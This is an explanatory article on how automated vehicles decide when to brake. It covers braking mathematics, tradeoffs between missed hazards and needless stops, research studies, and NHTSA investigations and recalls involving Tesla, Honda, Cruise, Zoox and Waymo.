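A car may not need to brake yet, even for an object that is certainly real. Time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) is 2.2 seconds from a stationary object 40 metres ahead. A car at 20 mph is also 2.2 seconds from an object 20 metres ahead, but it can stop in time with much gentler braking.

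The two cars differ in required deceleration, the constant braking needed to stop in the distance available. It equals v²/2d for speed v and distance d. The faster car needs 17.9²/80, or 4.0 metres per second squared, and the slower one needs 2.0. For a moving object, engineers usually replace the car's speed with the closing speed. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the most the brakes can deliver. When it reaches 1, the car has to brake immediately and at full strength.

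A practical rule also has to allow for delays. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) subtracted from the distance a 2.5-metre safety gap and the distance the car travels during a 0.4-second delay. Their simulated car brakes when stopping within the remaining distance would require a deceleration above 3 metres per second squared. Suppose it is approaching a stopped car at 15 metres per second. At 50 metres, the usable distance is 50 − 2.5 − 6 = 41.5 metres and the required deceleration is 2.7, so the rule does not trigger. At 45 metres, the required deceleration is 3.1, and the car brakes at 1.2 times that, or 3.7.

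As a milder step, the system also stops the car from speeding up when the time to collision falls below three seconds. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, this happens 24 metres from the obstacle, when the required deceleration is only about 1.7 metres per second squared. At city speeds, the car therefore stops accelerating well before it brakes.

### The cost of waiting for confirmation

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. In the example with one real hazard in 10,000 detections, each alarm multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The probability rises to about 1% after one alarm, about 50% after two in a row, and about 99% after three. A car that waited for three alarms in a row would still respond to 97% of real hazards, since 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is 0.97.

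This calculation assumes that each frame is an independent test, which is often untrue. Steam from a manhole looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so three detections of it may carry little more information than one. A phantom object that the software tracks for many seconds will pass any three-frame check.

Waiting also leaves the car less room to stop. The table gives the distance a car covers during a one-second wait and the distance it then needs to stop under hard braking (7 metres per second squared).

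| Speed | Distance covered in one second | Distance to stop at 7 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 9 m | 6 m | 15 m |
| 40 mph | 18 m | 23 m | 41 m |
| 60 mph | 27 m | 51 m | 78 m |

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph when a person appears 30 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, it stops with about 7 metres to spare. If it waits one second, it has 12 metres left and hits the person at about 27 mph. Most systems wait much less. Requiring three consecutive lidar scans to detect the person before braking, at ten scans a second, adds 0.2 seconds after the first scan, or about 3.6 metres at 40 mph.

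A brief loss of detection can delay braking just as a long wait does. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car following another on a highway and made the lead car disappear from the follower's software for more than 0.4 seconds. The follower hit the lead car in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when detection worked normally. When the lead car reappeared, the software treated it as a new object, and emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A car at 65 mph travels about 17 metres in that time. Keeping an object's history through a brief gap in detection avoids some of this delay.

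### Slowing gently while uncertain

The rule offers only two choices, but a car can also slow down a little while it collects more evidence. Suppose the car in the last example brakes at 2 metres per second squared during its one-second wait. It then starts braking hard at 15.9 metres per second instead of 17.9, and needs 35 metres in total to stop instead of 41. It would still hit the person who appeared 30 metres ahead, but at about 19 mph instead of 27. The impact would have less than half the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

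If the alarm is false, the car has lost about 4 mph, and the driver behind can easily match that. Gentle slowing therefore has a lower threshold than hard braking. Suppose needless slowing does a twentieth as much harm as a needless hard stop, and slowing averts half the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the threshold for slowing is 0.05/(0.05 + 500), or about 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold for a hard stop. The car can start to slow on very weak evidence and brake hard only if the evidence gets stronger.

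Gentle braking can slow a car more than hard braking if it lasts long enough. Kaul and colleagues scored each phantom object by multiplying its duration by the average braking it would have required, which gives the total speed the car would have lost. In one scene, a phantom that required only 1.46 metres per second squared lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds, and scored 17.5 metres per second, the highest of the three phantoms they examined. The other two required much harder braking, 6.4 and 5.8 metres per second squared, but lasted only three frames each and scored 9.5 and 8.7.

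The score measures disruption better than danger. A driver following the car has 12 seconds to adapt to gentle braking but very little time to react to a sudden stop. The two short phantoms were also well outside the car's lane, so a system that used a map would probably have ignored them.

For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues recorded the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment and the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. In the same scene, the software missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames. Braking alone would have required 10 metres per second squared, the highest value the scale allows, but a gentle swerve of about 0.5 would have avoided the vehicle. The severity of a miss therefore depends partly on whether the next lane is free. The researchers say their scores help find errors worth studying but don't replace tests in which the car reacts.

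### A backup brake in 400,000 simulated encounters

Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, tested a backup braking system with its own lidar. The system takes the path planned by the main driving software and monitors the strip of road that the car's body will sweep through. It brakes if an object in the strip leaves too little time or distance, usually after two or three consecutive scans.

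The shape of the strip affects whether the system detects hazards in time. In a separate test, the researchers placed an obstacle at the outer edge of the path. With a simpler watch area, a parallelogram in front of the car, the system detected every obstacle, but the car hit it in 36.1% of trials because detection came too late on tight bends. A strip that followed the curve prevented all the collisions.

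The researchers then ran 200,000 trials in which a vehicle ahead braked, and 200,000 in which a small target crossed the car's path at walking to running speed. The car travelled at 3 to 30 km/h, and the software received deliberately noisy measurements. For each trial, they also simulated a car that never braked and one that braked at the earliest possible moment, to find which collisions would have happened without braking and which ones prompt braking could have avoided.

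| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that braking could not avoid | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions for which the system braked | 140,217 | 26,276 |
| Trials with no collision to avoid | 18 | 71,497 |
| Needless braking in those trials | 4 | 799 |

The system missed only 75 avoidable collisions with the vehicle ahead, all during slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. At 3 km/h, a car can stop in about 5 centimetres, so the required deceleration stays low until the car is almost touching the vehicle. But the car travels about 8 centimetres between scans. These misses are probably the least harmful.

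The false-alarm rate in the same trials, 4 out of 18, means very little because the trials contained almost no opportunities for needless braking. The vehicle ahead always braked and was never more than 15 metres away when the trial began, so a car that did nothing nearly always hit it.

The crossing trials are more informative. The system missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and braked needlessly in 1.12% of the trials without an avoidable collision. It had only a few scans to measure the motion of a target stepping into the strip, and the researchers had set the confirmation rules to keep needless stops rare. They accepted the misses because the main driving software should handle any crossing that it can see in time. The results also measure whether the system commanded braking, not whether the car avoided the crash. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the impact would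 have happened, and the simulated brakes had no effect for the first 0.2 seconds.

In the crossing trials, about 97% of braking commands were justified, counting only those that responded to an avoidable collision or were needless. This would not hold on a real street, because the simulation contained one avoidable collision for every two harmless crossings. If only one crossing in 10,000 were on a collision course, less than 1% of stops would be justified at the same error rates. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower than 1.12%, since most pedestrians leave more room than the simulated targets did, but a good result in a test full of hazards still does not carry over directly to ordinary driving. The trials also had only one object at a time and did not go above 30 km/h.

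### Why retuning moves errors around

Changing a threshold does not make the software better at telling real hazards from false ones. Hiratsuka and colleagues tested several settings for their emergency brake on 41 recorded simulator runs that ended in a frontal collision and 62 that ended without incident. At the loosest setting, the system monitored 1.6 metres on either side of the planned path and had to detect an object four times. At the strictest, it monitored 1.3 metres, needed six detections and braked only when the required deceleration was higher.

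| Setting | Collisions for which the brake triggered at least one second ahead (of 41) | Clean runs with needless braking (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 36 | 38 |
| Chosen | 29 | 19 |
| Strictest | 24 | 15 |

Every step that reduced needless braking also made the system miss some real collisions. In an earlier trial of the settings, most false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb, whose outlines in the camera image extended into the watched path. Narrowing the path removed many of these false alarms but contributed to later misses. With the chosen setting, the car was still at fault in 12 collisions across 150 simulated scenes. In six of them, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and entered the narrow path too late or not at all.

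The emergency brake reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 35 to 12, but it raised the number in which another vehicle rear-ended the car from 15 to 25. The simulator's scoring did not count rear-end collisions as the car's fault, so it rewarded the extra braking. In effect, the scoring rule set a low C_FP, which led to the chosen brake settings. The researchers warn that causing such crashes would be a serious hazard on a real road. The researchers also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

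*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern in robots. Training the software with a heavier penalty for missing serious failures raised the share of them it predicted from 85.1% to 98.5%, but false alarms rose from 14.3% to 33.3%. Much of the gain came from raising more alarms rather than from getting better at telling when a failure was coming.

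### How better information reduces both errors

A second sensor that makes different mistakes can check a detection without the delay of a second look. If a camera and a radar each multiply the odds of a real hazard by 99 and their errors are independent, simultaneous detection by both raises the probability from 0.01% to about 50%. Disagreement also helps the car identify false alarms, such as steam that lidar flags and radar does not. The car can then brake for more real hazards and fewer false ones at the same threshold.

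The same can happen when software uses one sensor better. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), software processed a camera image in low resolution, then calculated where an undetected object would change the car's decision. It processed only those places, and any objects the decision already depended on, in high resolution. The braking rule stayed the same. The car slowed gently from a required deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared and braked hard from 3.5.

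Across 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, the method missed an average of 0.28 required braking episodes per drive and braked hard needlessly 3.07 times. Using only the low-resolution image gave 0.44 misses and 4.25 needless hard stops. Examining the whole image at the higher resolution gave 0.33 and 3.97, though the difference in misses between this version and the method could be due to chance. On recorded drives, the method braked needlessly less often than the whole-image version but caught 2 to 4 percentage points fewer of the episodes that required braking.

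In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network for automatic emergency braking that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto installed in hundreds of thousands of privately owned cars. They tested versions of it on 2,000 simulated accidents and 6,000 safe scenes designed to provoke false alarms, and scored each version out of 100 for safety and for avoiding needless braking. Hand-written rules scored 47.5 for safety and 96.2 for avoiding needless braking. One common training method raised safety to 62.4 but lowered the braking score to 85.7, much as a looser threshold would. Li Auto's final method scored 67.8 and 97.7. Both training methods used the same amount of driving data, but Li Auto's set aside human labels that looked unreliable and used a simple check on time to collision to remove training examples that wrongly marked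 safe scenes as dangerous.

For the first 10 million kilometres, the network recorded when it would have braked but did not control the brakes. Company staff reviewed every case and judged that real hazards outnumbered false alarms by more than 100 to 1. Such reviews rely on judgement. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) explains that real and false activations are hard to tell apart in road recordings. Once the network could apply the brakes, cars with it went 35% further between accidents than cars with rules alone.

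The 100-to-1 figure covers only the occasions when the network triggered, so it does not show how many hazards the network missed. An emergency brake can wait for strong evidence because a human driver should already be responding to most hazards. A robotaxi has no driver to catch what it misses, so its designers have reason to accept more needless slowing to miss fewer obstacles.

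## Hard braking with nothing in the way

Needless hard braking can injure the people in the car and surprise the driver behind, so designers who accept more of it also accept some harm. Since 2022, NHTSA has opened at least five investigations into this kind of braking. They covered Tesla's driver assistance, automatic emergency braking in two groups of Honda models, and the automated driving systems of Cruise and Zoox.

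### Tesla's slowdowns on open highways

In late 2021, owners of new Teslas began complaining to NHTSA that their cars braked on highways for no reason they could see. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to take any action. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It lists about 25,900 incidents, nearly all from Tesla's own records, and 3,547 separate vehicles. If those vehicles account for all the incidents, about one car in 200 had the problem, an average of seven times each.

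Most complaints described a car using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving that lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

Those ranges cover very different decelerations:

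| Speed lost | Over one second | Over three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4.5 m/s², or 46% of gravity | 1.5 m/s², or 15% of gravity |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 8.9 m/s², or 91% of gravity | 3.0 m/s², or 30% of gravity |

The mildest case is like slowing for a red light. The most severe is close to the limit of what tyres can do on dry tarmac, and harder than the braking Uber's software reserved for emergencies. Few of the events can have been that severe, if only because frightened drivers are poor at timing things. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) requests the peak and average deceleration in each of 148 video clips that reviewers, apparently Tesla's own, had classed as false slowdowns. But the closing document gives only the ranges from the complaints.

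The agency identified no collisions, which is plausible for slowdowns of this size. If the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late and then slows exactly as the Tesla did, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. That is about 13 metres for a loss of 20 mph and 7 metres for a loss of 10 mph. At 70 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 31 metres and would have 18 metres left after a 20 mph slowdown. A driver half a second behind would have about 2 metres left.

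NHTSA gave similar reasons for closing the case. The braking did not move the cars sideways in their lanes or use up enough of the gap behind them to cause a collision, so the agency saw "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". New reports also fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA stated that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that the agency may act again.

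Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022, partly to address the braking, so the fall in reports may mean that the cars improved. But NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Owners may have stopped complaining when the publicity faded, or when they got used to the fault.

The agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That fits the complaints about shadows, which a camera system can mistake for solid edges. If the later fall in reports is real, though, better software made up for much of the loss of radar.

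### The Bay Bridge pile-up

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla moved into the far-left lane of San Francisco's Bay Bridge and braked abruptly, setting off an eight-vehicle crash. The crash injured nine people, including a two-year-old, according to The Intercept (2023), which obtained the surveillance footage. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving had malfunctioned. McFarland reported in *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* that driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the crash and that the car had slowed to 7 mph.

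The Bay Bridge crash is consistent with NHTSA's finding of no collisions, because the investigation covered only the Model 3 and Model Y, and Claims Journal identifies the car as a 2021 Model S. But finding no collisions in two models is weaker evidence that Tesla's driver assistance is safe in general. NHTSA sent a special crash investigation team to the bridge, and Tesla did not respond to reporters' questions.

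It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the crash. Police could not establish whether Full Self-Driving was on, and a system that was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash was not necessarily on when the car changed lanes and braked. In their report, police described an unsafe lane change and said that the driver should have taken over if the software failed.

The car slowed far more than in the typical complaint. If it was travelling at 50 mph, it lost 43 mph, and a driver behind who reacted 1.5 seconds late would have ended up about 29 metres closer to it. The lane change made this more dangerous by putting the Tesla in front of a driver who had not chosen how closely to follow it.

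### Honda's emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is designed to brake hard, so a false alarm can be more dangerous than an unwanted slowdown from cruise control. NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas in February 2022. In April 2024, it extended the case to around 3 million Accords and CR-Vs and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. Owners sent 1,294 of the complaints directly to NHTSA, alleging a crash in 31 of them.

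Honda told the agency that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts can be true, because a system that brakes only on a particular bend in a particular light will probably work normally at the dealership, and it may be working within its specification when it brakes with nothing in the way.

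In July 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) asked Honda for more data. The investigation still appeared to be open in December 2026, with no recall. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a second case, which covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda gave much the same explanation in that case.

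### Zoox and Cruise

In the robotaxi cases, the software often misjudged the movements of a real person nearby. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA began investigating Zoox in May 2024 after two Zoox cars braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused an injury. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

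Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the cars could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Braking for someone behind the car makes a collision more likely. If a robotaxi is doing a steady 25 mph and a motorcycle 15 metres behind it is doing 35 mph, the rider has 3.4 seconds to slow down or move aside. If the robotaxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rider has only 1.7 seconds.

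Zoox had updated all the affected driverless vehicles by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025 after Zoox supplied data indicating that the update had fixed the problem.

The Cruise investigation started in December 2022, after reports of two injuries in three rear-end crashes, according to Insurance Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) analysed 7,632 hard-braking events, meaning any deceleration above a set threshold, justified or not. It found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

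That is one crash for every 763 hard-braking events, but the rate for needless braking could be much higher. NHTSA did not say how many of the events were needless. If a tenth of them were, and all ten crashes followed needless braking, there would be about one crash for every 76 needless events.

Cruise's recall notice gave three possible causes of the braking. The software might mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors might lose precision at such short range, or the car might react wrongly to something ahead. A tailgater could therefore cause the braking and then run into the car.

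Cruise met NHTSA officials in February and May 2024 to show them its updated software. The agency still asked for a recall on 17 July, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and Cruise filed one on 9 August for all 1,194 of its vehicles. The company said it didn't think a recall was needed but had agreed to one to resolve the investigation. NHTSA closed the case that month, citing Cruise data that showed less hard braking after the updates. General Motors shut down the business a few months later, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*, so the new software has no long driving record to check that data against.

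The five cases look comparable until one considers what NHTSA counted in each:

| System | Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, driver assistance | 695,000 | About 25,900 reported incidents | None identified | Closed June 2026, no action |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 reports | 47 alleged | Apparently still open |
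| Honda Insight and Passport, emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 reports | 3 alleged | Upgraded January 2025 |
| Cruise, automated driving | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | Recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox, automated driving | 258 | Number of hard-braking events not published | 4 | Recall, March 2025 |

Cruise's computers recorded every deceleration above the threshold, while Honda owners had to complain and were more likely to do so after a crash. Robotaxi companies, unlike private owners, must also report crashes to NHTSA. Dividing crashes by vehicles would make Zoox look about a thousand times worse than Honda, but robotaxis spend far more hours a day on the road, many of them among cyclists and pedestrians.

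### Injuries without a collision

A hard stop can injure people even if nothing hits the car. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. The records included at least 24 injuries to people testing Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025, among them whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear. Most involved abrupt braking or swerving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots and that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded into new cities.

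Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. BGR describes at least two more injuries from hard braking for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking for road debris that did not exist. They also described "nogo" events, which better detection would not prevent, because they happen when an internal fault shuts down the whole automated driving system and the car stops abruptly.

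Some of the hard stops had a good reason. SlashGear mentions a Waymo that braked so hard for children in its path that its test driver was injured and needed 175 days off work.

Waymo said that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said that it took worker injuries seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Neither reply included the number of needless stops. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after the recall.

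Passengers may be affected differently from test drivers, who spend whole shifts in the car, often with newer software that the company has not yet approved for the public. Zoox reports only employees' injuries to the workplace regulator, so those records don't show how often its passengers experience such stops.

### What happened in 78 serious Waymo crashes

Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos, from August 2025 to March 2026, gives an idea of how often needless braking contributes to a serious crash. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

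| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

The reviewers suspected needless braking in only two of the rear-end crashes. In one, the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, the Waymo started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason in its report.

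The count of two is probably too low, because the reviewers relied on Waymo's own descriptions and could identify needless braking only if an account was odd or left a gap. A car waiting at a red light is unlikely to be at fault, so any further cases are most likely among the 13 crashes into a moving Waymo and the six in which it was yielding. Even if needless braking contributed to all 19, that would be about a quarter of the 78 crashes. The review does not show whether other drivers hit Waymos from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars.

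Understanding AI's earlier review, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, found a similar pattern in 45 serious crashes from February to August 2025. Other drivers were mostly or completely to blame for 37 of the 41 that involved a driving mistake. In 26 of those, someone ran into the back of a Waymo, which was stationary or moving at less than 3 mph in all but two cases.

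### Stopping in the wrong place

Waymo's worst stopping mistakes had more to do with where the cars stopped than how hard they braked. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that the company had not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles coming up the ramp got around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, the driver of a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

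Nothing touched the Waymo, so a search limited to crashes in which a vehicle hit a robotaxi would miss this one, even though the robotaxi's position led to it. The stop also became more dangerous the longer it lasted, because each new driver on the ramp had to avoid the car.

When a robotaxi meets a situation it can't handle, it has to stop. Stopping in the lane may be the safest choice on a quiet street, but it is one of the most dangerous on a freeway ramp. NHTSA studied Cruise vehicles that had become stuck and found that none of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, but it concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car was and how easily others could see it.

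Stopping in the middle of a manoeuvre can also put the car in someone's way. In San Francisco, a stopped car blocked a Waymo from moving right, and the Waymo halted partly between two lanes, where a driver scraped its side trying to pass. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. The Waymo might have avoided the cyclist by continuing. A Zoox that stopped in a crosswalk for an oncoming car had a similar collision with a scooter rider.

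Staying put after a crash can do further harm. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo moving at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard, but ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the vehicle. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road in 2023. A rule of always staying still would have prevented the dragging but made the teenager's injury worse, so the car needs to detect whether someone is under it.

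One Waymo was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that such cases could be judged by whether the stop was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second test is more lenient to Waymo, because human taxi drivers often stop where they shouldn't.

A fault that affects a whole fleet can stop many cars in dangerous places at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

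### Whether the driver behind is at fault

Defenders of robotaxis often argue that a driver who hits the car in front was following too closely or not paying attention. Traffic law generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop, and the argument is convincing for the 24 Waymos that were stopped at signs and lights, but less so when the car in front did something unusual. Two crashes in Phoenix are good tests of the argument because the Waymo braked for a real animal in both.

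In May 2025, a Waymo braked for a cat crossing the road but still hit it, and the cat ran away. Several vehicles then ran into the Waymo and one another. An airbag went off, but no one was hurt. The drivers behind had left too little room. The reviewers also asked whether the Waymo should have detected the cat earlier and stopped more gently, but Waymo's report did not include enough detail to tell.

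How early the Waymo detected an obstacle could have decided whether a careless driver behind hit the Waymo. Suppose it was travelling at 35 mph with a car one second behind, a gap of about 16 metres. If the Waymo detects an animal 17 metres ahead, it has to brake at about 7 metres per second squared to stop in time. A driver behind who starts braking 1.5 seconds later, and equally hard, needs a 23-metre gap to avoid a crash, so they hit the Waymo. If the Waymo detects the animal 41 metres ahead, it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The same driver, reacting and braking as before, then uses only about 6 metres of the gap and stops safely.

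In December 2025, a Waymo braked for a dog that had entered the road and moved into the right-hand lane, where another vehicle hit it from behind. If that vehicle had been following the Waymo, its driver should have left more room. If it was already in the right-hand lane, the Waymo cut into its path and took away the gap its driver had kept. Understanding AI's summary doesn't make clear which happened, so the damage to the back of the Waymo is weak evidence of who was to blame.

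The software may also need fixing even when another driver is legally to blame. The driver behind may be at fault in all the Zoox and Cruise rear-end crashes, but NHTSA still treated the braking as a safety problem because it raised the risk of a collision. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly will sometimes have an inattentive driver behind it.

Even a real hazard does not always justify a hard stop. The braking rule assumed that stopping for a real hazard did no harm, but a car close behind may hit the one that stops. Suppose that hitting a cat counts as one unit of harm, and that a hard stop has a 10% chance of causing a crash 50 times as bad. Stopping then has an expected harm of 5 units, so it is better to hit the cat. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the small shape is a crawling child, and hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as hitting a cat, then carrying on has an expected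 harm of about 11 units. That is more than the 5 units from stopping, so the car should brake.

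## Obstacles that cars hit or drove through

Driverless cars also hit real obstacles. The software may fail to detect an object, detect it but rate it harmless (which is correct for a plastic bag), or classify it as a hazard and drive on anyway.

These failures affect the braking rule in different ways. If the car does not detect an object, its estimated probability of a hazard stays near zero. If it detects the object but classifies it as harmless, it underestimates how severe a collision would be. A car that recognizes the hazard but drives on may have estimated both correctly but given more weight to something else, such as another hazard or the danger of stopping on a fast road.

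The best public evidence about robotaxis comes from the recall reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. In its reports on poles, gates, flooded roads and construction zones, Waymo left the cause field empty or marked it "not reported", though the defect descriptions sometimes give a partial explanation.

### Vehicles that Tesla's cameras lost in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust can keep it from detecting another vehicle. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of crashes in these conditions in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

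Tesla had added software meant to recognize when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to recognize common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

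In these cases the software failed to detect the obstacle and also failed to detect that its own view was poor. The second failure matters because the human driver is the backup. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 44 metres before braking and another 60 metres while braking hard. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, the driver needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed.

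Losing track of a vehicle is a different fault from never detecting it. If the cameras recorded the vehicle before the glare hid it, the software could have kept estimating its position for a few seconds. Uber's software had a similar fault, because it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. If the cameras never recorded the vehicle, only another sensor or a lower speed would have helped.

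Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum. It is reviewing six more recent incidents.

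### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. A car at that speed can stop gently in about two metres. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge separating it from the drivable surface.
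- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The car's intended path ran through the pole.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The software therefore detected the pole but rated it almost harmless. The last condition implies that a rubbish bin beside the pole could have kept the car away from it. Waymos may have passed many other poles safely for reasons unrelated to the poles, and anyone watching would have assumed that the software recognized them.

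By 3 June, Waymo had updated the software in every affected vehicle to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, though it did not state whether it had changed the damage scores. By 6 June, the cars were also using a map with hard road edges around such objects. The map protects a car even if the software misjudges a pole, but it does not cover poles added after the mapping.

Safe Autonomy (2024), a blog critical of the industry's testing, asked how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. As a partial explanation, it suggested that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. A pole at the side is rarely in a car's path, so millions of ordinary miles might hardly test its damage score. This doesn't explain why simulation missed the problem, because engineers can put a simulated pole wherever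 they like.

### Flood water and plastic posts

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reported no injuries. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

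This is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard and driving on anyway. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt, because the software may have assigned deep water a low probability. But it slowed the car, so it did not treat the water as harmless. Waymo described the fault only for higher-speed roads and did not explain why. A needless stop is more dangerous there, so the software may have required stronger evidence before stopping completely.

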